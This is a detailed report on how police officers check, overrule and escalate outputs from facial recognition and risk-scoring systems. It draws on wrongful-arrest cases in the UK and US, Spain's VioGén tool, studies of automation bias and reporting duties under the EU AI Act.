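The College's live guidance does not cover searches of stored images. The Metropolitan Police's *Retrospective Facial Recognition* policy sets out how that force handles them:

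1. Whoever requests the search records that less intrusive methods have failed or would not work.
2. The operator selects the face, and the software returns possible matches in order of similarity.
3. The operator judges each one and must not assume that a highly ranked candidate is the right person.
4. If a match seems viable, the operator writes a report naming the features that look alike, such as the nose, hairline or a scar. The operator also confirms having considered the quality of both images, the lighting and the time between them.
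5. The investigator receives the report with a warning that it is intelligence, not an expert comparison, and does not meet the legal requirements for identification evidence.
6. The investigator decides what to do next.

Police turn to face search when other methods have not produced a name, so the case file may contain nothing else that points to a particular person. Officers therefore have to find corroborating evidence after the search.

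The Met also makes it slightly harder to reject a match than to accept one. An operator who doubts a match because of, say, poor lighting should consider asking a specialist team for a second opinion before rejecting it, but the force does not ask for a second opinion before an operator accepts a match. An investigator who decides to take no further action must also record why. The force presumably does not want to lose suspects, which is reasonable, but Article 14 puts the second person's check before police act on a match, when a mistake does more harm.

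On arrests, the Met is less definite than British Transport Police. After a viable match, a constable is "entitled to consider" whether there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, which leaves open whether a match is always enough. The Met lists corroboration among the things an officer "may" do short of taking action. The Met does tell investigators in its standard warning to follow all viable lines of enquiry. A plain statement that a match alone is not enough for an arrest would help an inexperienced detective more.

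A retrospective match is also harder to check than a live alert. On the street, an officer can often check an alert by establishing who the person is. But if detectives visit a man whose name came from a face search, his passport will confirm only that he is the man in the database, not that he is the man in the image from the shop.

### What would remain without the match?

As a test, Eurasia Review proposes asking what reliable evidence would still connect the person to the offence if the name the software suggested were not in the file.

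Detectives can use evidence that they found because of the match. For example, if the match leads them to a man's flat and they find the stolen watch there, the watch connects him to the burglary even without the match. They cannot count evidence that an innocent lookalike would also produce. An innocent man who resembles the burglar in a CCTV still will probably resemble him in a driving licence photograph too, but he is much less likely to have left fingerprints on the window or to have the watch.

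The Home Office describes two human checks, first by the operator and then by the investigator. On this test, they add little if both people only look at the faces, because doing so can't corroborate a match, though it may catch a bad one.

Alvi Choudhury's arrest shows how little a visual check may be worth. Thames Valley Police relied on its officers' own assessment of the images, but officers who compared the same two faces after the arrest reached the opposite conclusion. According to Prospect's *The rise of facial recognition policing*, Choudhury had been working at the time of the burglary and had never been to Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles from his home. The arresting officers would not consider this. When detectives finally showed him the picture of the suspect, he asked whether it looked anything like him, and they laughed at the lack of resemblance.

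Even a correct facial recognition match can lead police to the wrong person. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes the arrest of a man in Florida. A sex offender had copied two photographs from the man's Facebook page and used them on a dating app to contact an undercover police officer he believed was a 13-year-old girl. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office used facial recognition to identify the man in the photographs and arrested him. He lost his job, and a court ordered him to live apart from his children.

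The software had made no mistake, so looking more closely at the pictures would not have helped. Detectives needed evidence that the man controlled the account, such as records of the devices or internet connections that had used it.

### Angela Lipps

A woman in Fargo, North Dakota, used a fake military ID to withdraw large sums from a bank. A face search on the surveillance video pointed to Angela Lipps, from Tennessee. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, the officer in charge appears to have approved her arrest based on the match and a comparison with her driving licence and social media photographs.

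Without the match, no evidence remained. The other photographs showed only what Lipps looked like and that she still resembled the woman in the video.

Her bank records were the evidence against the match, because they showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee when the fraud was taking place in Fargo. Her lawyer obtained them by asking her. Detectives who did not want to warn a fraud suspect by telephoning her could have sought the records from her bank through the courts, or looked for any sign that she had travelled to North Dakota, where she says she had never been.

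The time to overrule the recommendation was before the police swore an affidavit, the statement that told a court they had grounds for an arrest. Until then, Lipps would have stayed at home if nobody had acted, but once there was a warrant, somebody had to step in to keep her out of jail. The US Marshals who came to her house had no reason to reopen the investigation, since their job was to carry out the arrest.

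Prosecutors could also have rejected the match. Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, pointed out that they had reviewed the case and found enough evidence to charge her. That is some defence of the detectives, but a review by prosecutors is not much use if the file contains only the detectives' evidence.

Biometric Update's figures for her time in custody range from four to six months. Police held her in Tennessee for most of that time before taking her to North Dakota, and she was released on Christmas Eve. By then she was falling behind on her bills, and she later lost her house, her car and her dog. Prosecutors can refile the charges if they find more evidence.

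### Jalil Richardson

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car from someone he had met in a grocery store car park, learned that it was stolen and went to the police. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". That figure was a similarity score, not the probability that Richardson had sold the car.

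Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, 400 miles away, and his time cards showed he was at work when the sale took place. A colleague could have clocked in for him, but the time cards would have given detectives a reason to call his employer and ask who had seen him that day.

They could have made that call before seeking a warrant. Richardson says nobody contacted him or tried to find out whether he had been in Florida. Police held him 33 days in North Carolina, which was a second opportunity to check, and then another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He told reporters he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

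The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denies that facial recognition was necessarily the deciding factor and says its detectives use every available resource. Sheriff T.K. Waters had said of an earlier case that he would probably throw any detective who offered a face match as grounds for an arrest out of his office. But the only other investigative step Reason could identify in Richardson's case was a photo line-up that detectives showed to the buyer and his brother.

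In the earlier case, police in neighbouring Jacksonville Beach arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to abduct a child, although he lived and worked 300 miles away. In all these cases, the distance should have made police hesitate. The Florida database that the sheriff's office can search holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photographs. Most of the people in it live a long way from any given crime, so an innocent lookalike probably will too. Offenders also travel, so distance does not clear a suspect, but it does mean that detectives should look for evidence of the journey, such as a fuel purchase or a phone connecting to a local mast.

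### Why a line-up is weak corroboration

In a photo line-up, a witness looks at a picture of the suspect among pictures of fillers, people whom police know to be innocent. If there are six photographs and all fit the witness's description equally well, a witness who is guessing will pick an innocent suspect about one time in six. If the witness picks the suspect without hesitation, that is usually some evidence against him, because the police had some other reason to suspect him.

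A face search removes that protection because the software searches millions of photographs for people who look like the offender. If it returns an innocent man, he is in the line-up because of that resemblance. The American Civil Liberties Union, which is suing over Dillon's arrest, adds that police choose the fillers for their likeness to the candidate, not to the offender. The candidate may then be the person in the line-up who looks most like the man the witness remembers, so even an honest, careful witness can pick the wrong man.

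As a hypothetical example, suppose police have 200 face matches, of which 100 are right and 100 are wrong. Witnesses at line-ups pick out 80 of the guilty people, but also 60 of the innocent lookalikes. Of the 140 people they choose, 80 are guilty, or 57%, which is barely better than the 50% police started with.

Now suppose detectives check phone records instead, and these place 80 of the guilty people but only two of the innocent ones near the scene. Of those 82 people, 98% are guilty. The phone check does so much better because looking like an offender does not make someone's phone more likely to have been near the crime.

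A second witness does not solve the problem. If the buyer and his brother had both picked Richardson, they would have been responding to the same resemblance, so their agreement would have been weaker evidence than it seemed.

Detroit's police have had to change their procedures because of this. They wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false match, and a 2024 court settlement set new rules, according to Eurasia Review. Detectives may not hold a line-up based on a face match alone, or seek an arrest warrant with only a match and the line-up that followed from it. They must document reliable, independent evidence and have a supervisor review it. Under those rules, Jacksonville's detectives would have needed other evidence connecting Richardson to the car before they showed anyone his photograph.

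## Do officers disagree with the system when they should?

An officer may know how to overrule an AI system and still never do it. In Spain, police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone will attack a victim of domestic violence again. Officers can change the estimate, but a 2014 study found that they kept it in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

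The 95% figure alone does not prove that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm, although *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, concludes from it that they are. They may be, but the figure would be the same if VioGén was wrong in 5% of cases and officers corrected exactly those, or if they changed one result in twenty at random.

### Two kinds of mistake

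An officer can accept a wrong match and stop an innocent passer-by, or reject a correct one and let a wanted person go. A force has to measure both mistakes, because it is easy to avoid one by making the other. For example, an officer who rejects every match will never stop someone because of a wrong one, but will also let go every wanted person the system correctly identifies.

These invented figures compare two teams. Each reviews 1,000 face matches, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong.

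| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches accepted | 10 of 50 (20%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Right matches rejected | 10 of 950 (1%) | 45 of 950 (5%) |
| All matches rejected | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Total mistakes | 20 | 90 |

Both teams overrule the system 5% of the time, but Team A catches 40 of the 50 wrong matches and Team B catches five. Team B would make fewer mistakes if it accepted every match.

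To fill in such a table, a force has to find out which matches were right, including those its staff rejected, which normally nobody follows up. The force could ask a specialist to re-examine a sample of the rejected matches, although specialists also make mistakes. Or it could give staff test cases with known answers, but people may take more care when they know they are being tested.

### The Metropolitan Police trials

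The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, describe the last six deployments, which they watched from the control room and the street. The cameras produced 42 alerts that they could analyse:

| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
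| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |

Officers rejected more than a third of the alerts, so they do not appear to have trusted the system blindly. But 14 of the 22 people they stopped were not the person on the watchlist.

Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was 81% inaccurate and that the force had attacked the findings. That figure counts the eight alerts that officers confirmed as correct and the other 34 as errors. Nobody checked the identity of the people in 20 of those 34 alerts. Most of the 20 were probably wrong, since officers noted, for example, that two of the rejected matches paired people of different sexes, but the true error rate is unknown.

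Officers did not reject any alerts until midway through the third deployment that the researchers observed. By then they had accepted seven, six of which were wrong. Rejections became more frequent afterwards. Officers may have learned to doubt the system by seeing it fail, although the sites, watchlists and equipment changed too. At the early briefings, commanders reminded officers that an alert was never enough by itself, but at one briefing an officer also called the technology "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system", which probably made officers less willing to doubt it.

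The time pressure also made stops more likely. Control-room staff sometimes radioed a description to colleagues on the street while still deciding whether the match was credible, to avoid losing the person. Officers tried to stop the person every time, even when the control room went on to reject the match. During the last deployment, staff adopted a rule that officers should intervene if the control room was divided. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene".

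In that deployment, in Romford, officers on the street also received the alerts on handheld devices. On at least five occasions, they decided themselves to stop someone. Two of these stops led to the arrest of wanted people, and three were mistakes. Street officers often overruled the control room when it rejected a match but never when it accepted one, so their second opinion could add stops but did not prevent any.

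In one of the two arrests, the control room made the opposite mistake and rejected a correct match. The wanted person would have walked away if a street officer had not ignored that decision. Similarly, in Soho, one officer left the van to stop a man while a colleague was concluding that the two faces differed too much in age, and the man turned out to be the right one. These were two of only eight confirmed matches, so the 16 rejected alerts may well include other wanted people.

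The Met's current system is far more accurate, with ten false alerts out of 2,077 in 2024–25. This is better for the public, but an officer may work for months without seeing a false alert, and so get little practice in recognising one.

### VioGén

In Spain, an officer asks the victim a series of questions and enters the answers into VioGén, which gives a risk level from none to extreme. The protection she receives depends on that level. According to AlgorithmWatch, officers occasionally make discreet checks on women with the lowest scores, while women with the highest scores get an alarm button.

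Officers can raise the score by hand if they think the danger is greater, for example if a woman played down her husband's threats because he was in the next room. But they have reasons to leave a low score alone even when they doubt it. Raising it commits the police to more work, while accepting it takes no effort and may feel safer for the officer's career.

It is harder to tell whether an officer was right about a risk score than about a face match. Suppose an officer raises a woman's score, police protect her and nobody attacks her. The protection may have worked, or she may never have needed it. The most useful evidence would be how often women were attacked again after officers left their scores low. Researchers would also need to know what protection each woman received.

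Outsiders have not had the data to check this properly. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit. Eticas, which had offered a free, confidential audit since 2018, eventually tried to work out how the system behaved without inside access. It found that only 35% of women knew their risk score, so most could not have told police why a low rating was wrong.

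*Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (Spain in English, 2025) reports that the Spanish government has since announced significant updates to the programme following scrutiny of its effectiveness. The 95% figure dates from long before those updates, so it doesn't measure how often officers accept the new version's scores. Spain would need to count again and also record how many of the officers' changes to the scores were justified.

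### Officers trust advice that fits their expectations

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) report an experiment on when Dutch police officers trust an AI system's recommendation. About 400 officers received the survey, and 124 took part, completing 294 scenarios. Each scenario described a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing, and the officer had to choose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of them.

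Interviews had shown which place would seem right to most officers. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to drive to the nearest motorway. The system recommended the expected place in some scenarios and an unexpected one in others. It sometimes included a short explanation.

Officers trusted the recommendation more when it matched their professional judgement, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that they would follow the recommendation by just over a quarter. The explanations made no significant difference.

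Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not trust AI blindly. That is encouraging for cases where the system recommends something absurd, but officers will find it harder to catch a mistake that fits what they already believe. West Midlands Police, for example, accepted some of the false claims about Maccabi's supporters because they matched what the force already believed. Officers may also reject a correct recommendation because it contradicts a mistaken hunch.

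The effects were modest, and the scenarios had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show how often officers made either kind of mistake. It also tested only one type of explanation. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) argue that a good explanation should help an officer decide whether to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation, and that the explanation's value depends on the person and the task. Cross-checking is often the best choice for a detective, who usually has time to look for other evidence.

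### How a displayed result changes what people see

A face match can influence people even when they try to judge the pictures for themselves. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to compare 12 pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and the researchers attributed the labels either to a computer or to another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels did not indicate whether the faces matched.

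When two faces belonged to different people, volunteers mistook them for the same person 25% of the time with a "same person" label, 17% with a "different people" label and 19% with no label. The "same person" label made volunteers accept a weaker likeness as a match, but the labels did not make them worse at telling faces apart.

Labels said to come from a human had almost exactly the same effect as those from a computer. An investigator who hears that a colleague has checked a match may therefore be swayed as easily as one who sees the computer's result.

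Confidence scores have a similar effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), 149 American adults compared a picture of a robber with three candidates, each with a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the top-scored candidate's similarity to the robber at 4.21 on average, compared with 3.58 for the middle one and 3.20 for the lowest. The scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in ratings that remained after allowing for differences between participants.

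The candidates were lookalikes the researchers had found online, and presumably none was the robber. But 110 of the 149 participants picked one of them. In a second task, participants most often picked the candidate the researchers had described, again at random, as having committed similar crimes. Police might make the same mistake if they read a candidate's criminal record before comparing the faces. Most participants also did badly on an attention check, so careful professionals may be harder to mislead.

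People seem to be worst at judging a system's suggestions when faces are difficult to match, which is also when they seem to need the most help. In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) had 320 people judge 30 pairs of faces each. Most received suggestions from simulated systems, some of which were right 95% of the time and others only 5%. On harder pairs, bad suggestions misled participants more easily, and participants were less aware of how accurate the system was.

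But people also reject too much good advice. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, told 129 participants truthfully that a simulated system would be right on 92.3% of face pairs. Participants answered first, then saw the system's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but it would have reached 92.3% if they had accepted all the system's answers.

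The system's advice led participants to correct 1,513 wrong answers and abandon 138 right ones. When the system was wrong, participants switched to its answer in a third of the cases where their first answer was a guess, compared with 7% of those where they had felt certain. The participants were members of the public and, unlike most detectives, could not look at the faces again after seeing the advice.

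Simply encouraging officers to disagree more could therefore make their decisions worse. They need to disagree when the system is wrong, but a good system is right so often that an officer's unaided doubt about a likeness may not be a reliable sign of an error.

None of these experiments tested officers checking AI-drafted reports, so they are weak evidence about that task. Officers may miss even more mistakes in drafts, because a draft doesn't show what the software left out.

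### Can people do what oversight rules ask of them?

Many policies on government algorithms rely on a human to catch mistakes. Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 40 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argues that people cannot do the job these policies give them. The policies can then make a faulty tool seem acceptable, because officials can point to the human in charge instead of fixing or abandoning the tool.

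In an op-ed described in Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green and a co-author apply this criticism even to "meaningful" human involvement, the standard British law now uses. Working conditions make the problem worse. Green says in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) that human overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review.

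Evidence on face comparison supports much of Green's case. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* points out that the software is often more accurate than people and makes its errors on difficult cases, where people may be unable to correct them. If the software has made an error, an officer who only compares the two faces again is repeating the same task and is probably worse at it.

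British police did much what Green warns about when they cited staff training as a safeguard against their algorithm's bias.

Human oversight works much better when the human has information that the software lacked. Participants in the experiments had only the pictures, but police can also ask for a passport, check a suspect's shifts or look for the stolen goods. In the Met's trials, identity checks exposed 14 wrong matches that officers had accepted by eye. In Western Australia, officers arrested none of the nine people whom the cameras misidentified.

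This reply does not address the 14 people who had to prove their identity to police in London. It also depends on officers looking for the other evidence, which detectives in Fargo apparently did not do before Angela Lipps's arrest. Green's argument is therefore strongest against forces that treat the mere presence of an officer as a safeguard. A force that wants to rely on its officers to catch mistakes should first test whether they do, and choose a more accurate tool if they do not.

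### Changes that might help

A force could require operators to record their own judgement before they see the system's. In the experiments by Hua and colleagues and Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues, participants answered first, but wrong advice still misled them. Neither team compared this with showing the advice first, so their results do not show how much the order matters.

The practice would still help supervisors. If an operator records "probably different" and changes it to "same" after seeing the score, a supervisor can ask whether anything besides the score changed the operator's mind. Operators should also record how sure they are, because people who are guessing are the most likely to switch to the system's answer, even when it is wrong. The practice would suit searches of stored images better than live alerts, because during a live alert the person is already walking away.

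The evidence for hiding scores, at least at first, is more direct. Randomly assigned scores changed how similar faces looked to people. Fingerprint examiners showed a comparable bias in a 2012 experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. Researchers shuffled the candidates from a fingerprint search, and examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often identified it as a match, whether or not it was. Some examiners now recommend removing the scores and shuffling the list.

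Showing an operator only the system's verdict could be worse than showing both the verdict and the similarity score. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave one group of Londoners a similarity score for each pair of faces and another group only "match" or "mismatch". The groups were equally accurate, but people who saw only the verdict leaned towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. An operator should therefore compare the faces before seeing the score and verdict together. The investigator can still receive the score later.

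Another option is to plant known errors in operators' work, such as a candidate list that does not contain the right person. The evidence for this is indirect. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people missed nearly half of the mismatched faces when one pair in ten was a mismatch, but a quarter when half of the pairs were mismatches. Real errors can be rarer still, at about 3% of alerts in Western Australia. Planted errors would give operators more practice and show the force how many errors operators miss. It is less clear that they would make operators better at catching real ones.

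The force would have to remove each seeded error before anyone acted on it. It therefore couldn't seed false alerts in a live deployment, because an officer might stop an innocent person. Seeding errors is easier in AI-drafted reports, because a supervisor can use a closed case.

The last option is to add a second reviewer. Pairs of people compare faces more accurately than individuals, according to earlier research cited by Howard and colleagues, but the improvement is smaller than it would be if their mistakes were independent. Since another person's answer sways people as much as a computer's does, the second reviewer should not know what the first one decided.

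The force also has to decide what happens when two reviewers disagree. In Romford, one officer's "yes" was often enough for a stop. Suppose instead that both reviewers must accept a match, and that each accepts 20% of wrong matches and 90% of right ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they will accept only 4% of wrong matches, but only 81% of right ones. In practice, more than 4% of wrong matches will get through, because a lookalike who fools one reviewer will often fool the other.

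## When and how to escalate a concern

If a camera produces a wrong face match on each of two successive shifts, two officers may each reject one without knowing about the other. Somebody has to receive both reports to see that the camera, the software or its settings may be at fault.

An officer may also need to escalate a concern when the system's output is correct. Suppose a colleague breaks force policy by running a face search on a photograph of a peaceful protester, and the software finds the right name. There is no mistake to overrule, but someone with the power to stop such searches needs to know about the search.

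Most rejected outputs need no report, because passing over the wrong candidates is part of a face-search operator's job.

### What should prompt a report

CENTRIC asks users whether they know how to report data breaches and "unusual system outputs", which leaves each force to explain what counts as unusual. An officer can recognise these warning signs without technical knowledge:

- The system keeps making the same mistake, such as matching different people to one blurred custody photograph.
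- Its mistakes seem to fall mostly on one group, such as young Black women.
- It behaves differently after an update. For example, similarity scores are suddenly higher, or summaries start leaving out dates.
- Someone uses it for a purpose, or on people, that the force has not approved.
- Personal data may have gone to the wrong place, as when a detective pastes a victim's statement into a public chatbot.
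- Someone has come to harm, perhaps through a wrongful arrest or because a low risk score left a victim without protection.

A single suspected breach, unauthorised use or wrongful arrest is enough to justify a report. It is harder to judge when to report ordinary errors, because every system makes some. In its *Guidance on the continuous monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) and evolving technologies*, the College of Policing tells forces to set thresholds that trigger human review, retesting and a return to the ethics committee. These thresholds are limits on how badly a system may perform, not similarity scores.

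A lower limit catches more real problems but also triggers more unnecessary reviews. Suppose about 3% of a system's alerts are normally wrong, roughly as in Western Australia, and the force checks them in batches of 30. If it reviews the system whenever a batch contains at least three wrong alerts, chance alone will trigger a review for about 6% of batches. A limit of four would reduce that to about 1%. But if the true error rate had risen to 10%, the limit of three would catch the change in 59% of batches and the limit of four in only 35%. A review does much less harm than a series of wrongful stops, so three is the better limit for starting a review. Shutting the system down automatically might need a higher limit.

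An officer on the street cannot do this calculation, because it depends on other officers' alerts too. The College of Policing recommends having a product manager who watches for "data drift" and "concept drift". Data drift means the inputs have changed, perhaps because a town has installed new cameras. Concept drift means the inputs no longer predict the same thing, as when a risk tool relies on a pattern of offending that has since changed. The manager can count errors across the force only if officers record them.

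Officers should also report errors that fall on one group, even if they have seen only a few. Two false alerts, both for Black men, are very weak evidence of bias on their own, but the product manager may know of 20 more.

### Where a concern should go

An officer normally raises a concern with a supervisor first. It then goes to the system owner, the person in the force responsible for the product. The next step depends on the problem.

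| Who receives it | What to pass on | How soon | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The output, what contradicts it, and who else has received it | At once if police may stop or arrest someone, or leave someone in danger; otherwise by the end of the shift | Action on this output, and use by their own team |
| System owner | The same, plus the software version, the settings and any similar reports | The same day | The system, if the chief officer has given them that power |
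| Data protection officer | Whose data it is, where it went and when the officer noticed | At once | Nothing directly, but they can advise the chief officer to stop |
| Professional standards department | What a colleague appears to have done, and the evidence | The same day | A person's access, through the force's usual procedures |
| Supplier | Examples of the fault, without personal data the supplier does not need | Within two days, or sooner if the contract requires it | A faulty version, for every customer |
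| Outside regulator | What happened, whom it affected and what the force has done | Within 72 hours for most data breaches | The Information Commissioner can order a force to stop processing data |

Only the 72 hours is a legal deadline, and the other times are sensible defaults. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the 72 hours run from when the force becomes aware of the breach. The deadline does not apply if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. An officer who notices a breach at 6pm on Friday and mentions it at 9am on Monday may have used 63 of the 72 hours.

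Officers need a way to escalate a concern when their supervisor does not respond or is involved in the problem. A constable whose sergeant ordered an unauthorised search should be able to report it directly to the professional standards department. Members of the public also need a way to raise concerns, since a person police wrongly arrest is often the first to know that the match was wrong. The College of Policing asks forces to have a process for complaints from inside and outside the organisation.

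Officers may also have to report a concern to another force. Hampshire officers arrested Alvi Choudhury on a match from Thames Valley Police. They could have let him go, but they could not have corrected whatever had gone wrong in Thames Valley's search. Neither force could have changed the software, because the Police National Database is a national system. Reports from its users have to reach the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, or each force may keep discovering the same fault separately.

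The supplier may have no duty to investigate a report unless the contract includes one. CENTRIC therefore tells forces to write continued support into the contract, including monitoring, updates, and rights of audit and inspection. A force should also add a named contact and a deadline for replies. Otherwise, an officer's report of a dangerous fault could wait in the same queue as minor requests.

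### Who can suspend a system

The College of Policing tells forces to plan for an unacceptable risk and to work out how stopping one system would affect others. For example, switching off a transcription tool might leave a second tool with no text to summarise. The College lets each force decide who can switch off a system overnight.

An officer can decline to rely on a doubtful output without suspending the system. Suspending it for everyone takes more authority, and a force should say in advance who has that authority. The force could let any duty supervisor pause a system for 24 hours, after which the system owner would have to decide whether to bring it back. Pausing a system should be easier than restarting it, because someone may have only a suspicion when they pause it but should know what went wrong before they restart it.

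Police will feel pressure to restart a suspended AI system early. The National Police Chiefs' Council abandoned its stricter face-search threshold within weeks because forces were getting fewer leads. Forces notice lost leads quickly but may never hear about an innocent person whose photograph came up in a search.

From December 2027, Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act will require a police force to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The force does not have to prove first that the system is faulty. It must also inform the supplier or distributor and the regulator "without undue delay".

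Once a force identifies a "serious incident", it must immediately tell the supplier, and then the importer or distributor and the regulator. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a wrongful arrest after a false match could qualify. The force can hold back sensitive operational data, which is reasonable in a live investigation but could leave the supplier without the image that caused the error.

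Article 73 then requires the supplier to report to the regulator once it has found a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The limit is normally 15 days, but it is ten for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The time can run from when the police force became aware of the incident, so if an inspector leaves an internal report unread, the supplier may have less time to act. The supplier can send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the regulator, it must not alter the system in a way that would hide the cause.

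British officers have no equivalent duty to report a faulty AI system to a regulator. If a force suspends a face-search tool because it keeps picking out the wrong people, but no data breach has occurred, the force may be able to keep the matter between itself and the supplier.

### What to do while waiting

The officer should first stop other people from acting on the output by telling everyone who received it, including anyone a colleague forwarded it to. If police are holding someone because of the output, the officer should tell the custody sergeant at once. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the sergeant must release a detainee when the grounds for detention no longer apply and no other grounds justify it.

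The officer should then keep the input, output and settings unchanged. Running the search again with a better image may help the investigation, but the officer should save the new result separately. Someone who has pasted sensitive data into a chatbot should not delete the conversation, because the data protection officer may need it to establish what was shared. Pasting the same material into a second chatbot to check the first would create another breach.

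Police work has to continue in the meantime. A detective can return to witnesses, phone records and fingerprints. An officer who distrusts a risk score should assess the danger without it, rather than leave a victim unprotected while waiting for the software to be repaired.

Finally, the officer should write down whom they told and when, and agree a time for a reply. An hour is too long when someone is in a cell, but a week may be fine if the problem is a badly formatted summary. If no reply comes by the agreed time, the officer should go to the next person in the table.

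### The officer who phoned a sergeant in Reno

In September 2023, security guards stopped Jason Killinger as he was leaving the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada. The casino's facial recognition system had matched him to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. The guards called the police, and Richard Jager, a new officer, responded.

Killinger had several identity documents on him, including a Nevada driving licence with his photograph, and all of them identified him as someone other than the banned man. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager phoned his supervisor, Sergeant Carl DeSantis, about the contradiction. DeSantis told him to arrest Killinger and use fingerprints to establish his identity. Jager replied that he suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicles department,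 which issues licences.

Jager noticed that the evidence conflicted and was right to phone a superior before making the arrest. But Reno's police had no policy on facial recognition that could have guided the sergeant's answer. Jager later testified that they customarily accepted face matches from reputable businesses, and that he had made up to hundreds of arrests based on such matches.

A trained sergeant would have asked what connected Killinger to the banned man apart from his face. The court papers show no other connection. The sergeant could also have asked what would happen if police let Killinger go and he was the banned man. At worst, someone who had once fallen asleep in the casino would have left it. Fingerprints were a good way to establish Killinger's identity, but police arrested him to get them before they had enough evidence to detain him.

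In a deposition in January 2026, Jager took full responsibility. According to Killinger's amended complaint, he testified that the arrest should never have happened because a face match needed corroboration and there was none. He has since had training and says he would not make the same decision again. Jager's evidence makes it hard to accept the former police chief's statement, reported in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit* (Burt, 2026), that training officers on the software was not essential.

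In March 2026 a federal judge allowed Killinger to add the city to the lawsuit over its training. The casino has settled with him.

The police also had two later chances to learn about the problem. According to a *This Is Reno* article listed in the AI Incident Database, a detective concluded that Jager had wrongly jailed Killinger, but testified that she was ordered not to write a report. If her testimony is correct, the force kept an employee's correct finding out of its own records. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) reports that a former guard said up to half of the casino's alerts were false. The police needed the casino to tell them this because they regularly made arrests on its word.

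How much a phone call helps an officer therefore depends on who answers it. British forces could easily repeat Reno's mistake, because inspectors found that they mostly train the people who run face searches. A worried constable may first call a sergeant who has never run one. The force could give every supervisor a short list of questions to ask and the phone number of a trained, on-duty operator.

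### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software called Omnilert to search security camera footage for guns. On 20 October 2025 it flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was holding a crisp packet while sitting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, a joint statement with the police, gives most of the sequence of events. The time police sent the officers comes from the pupils' lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

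| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety managers and a police liaison officer review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who phones the local police station |
| 7.21 pm | Police send officers to the school |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

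According to the lawsuit, as Simpson (2026) describes it in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, eight officers came, several with guns drawn. They made the four boys kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* puts the cancellation after the search, but the official timeline puts it 17 minutes before the police arrived.

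A member of Omnilert's staff looked at the picture and forwarded it as a possible gun. The three officials who reviewed it next caught the mistake within two minutes, at 7.06. The protocol was clear. The school system's safety department validates or cancels an alert, and principals receive it only for information.

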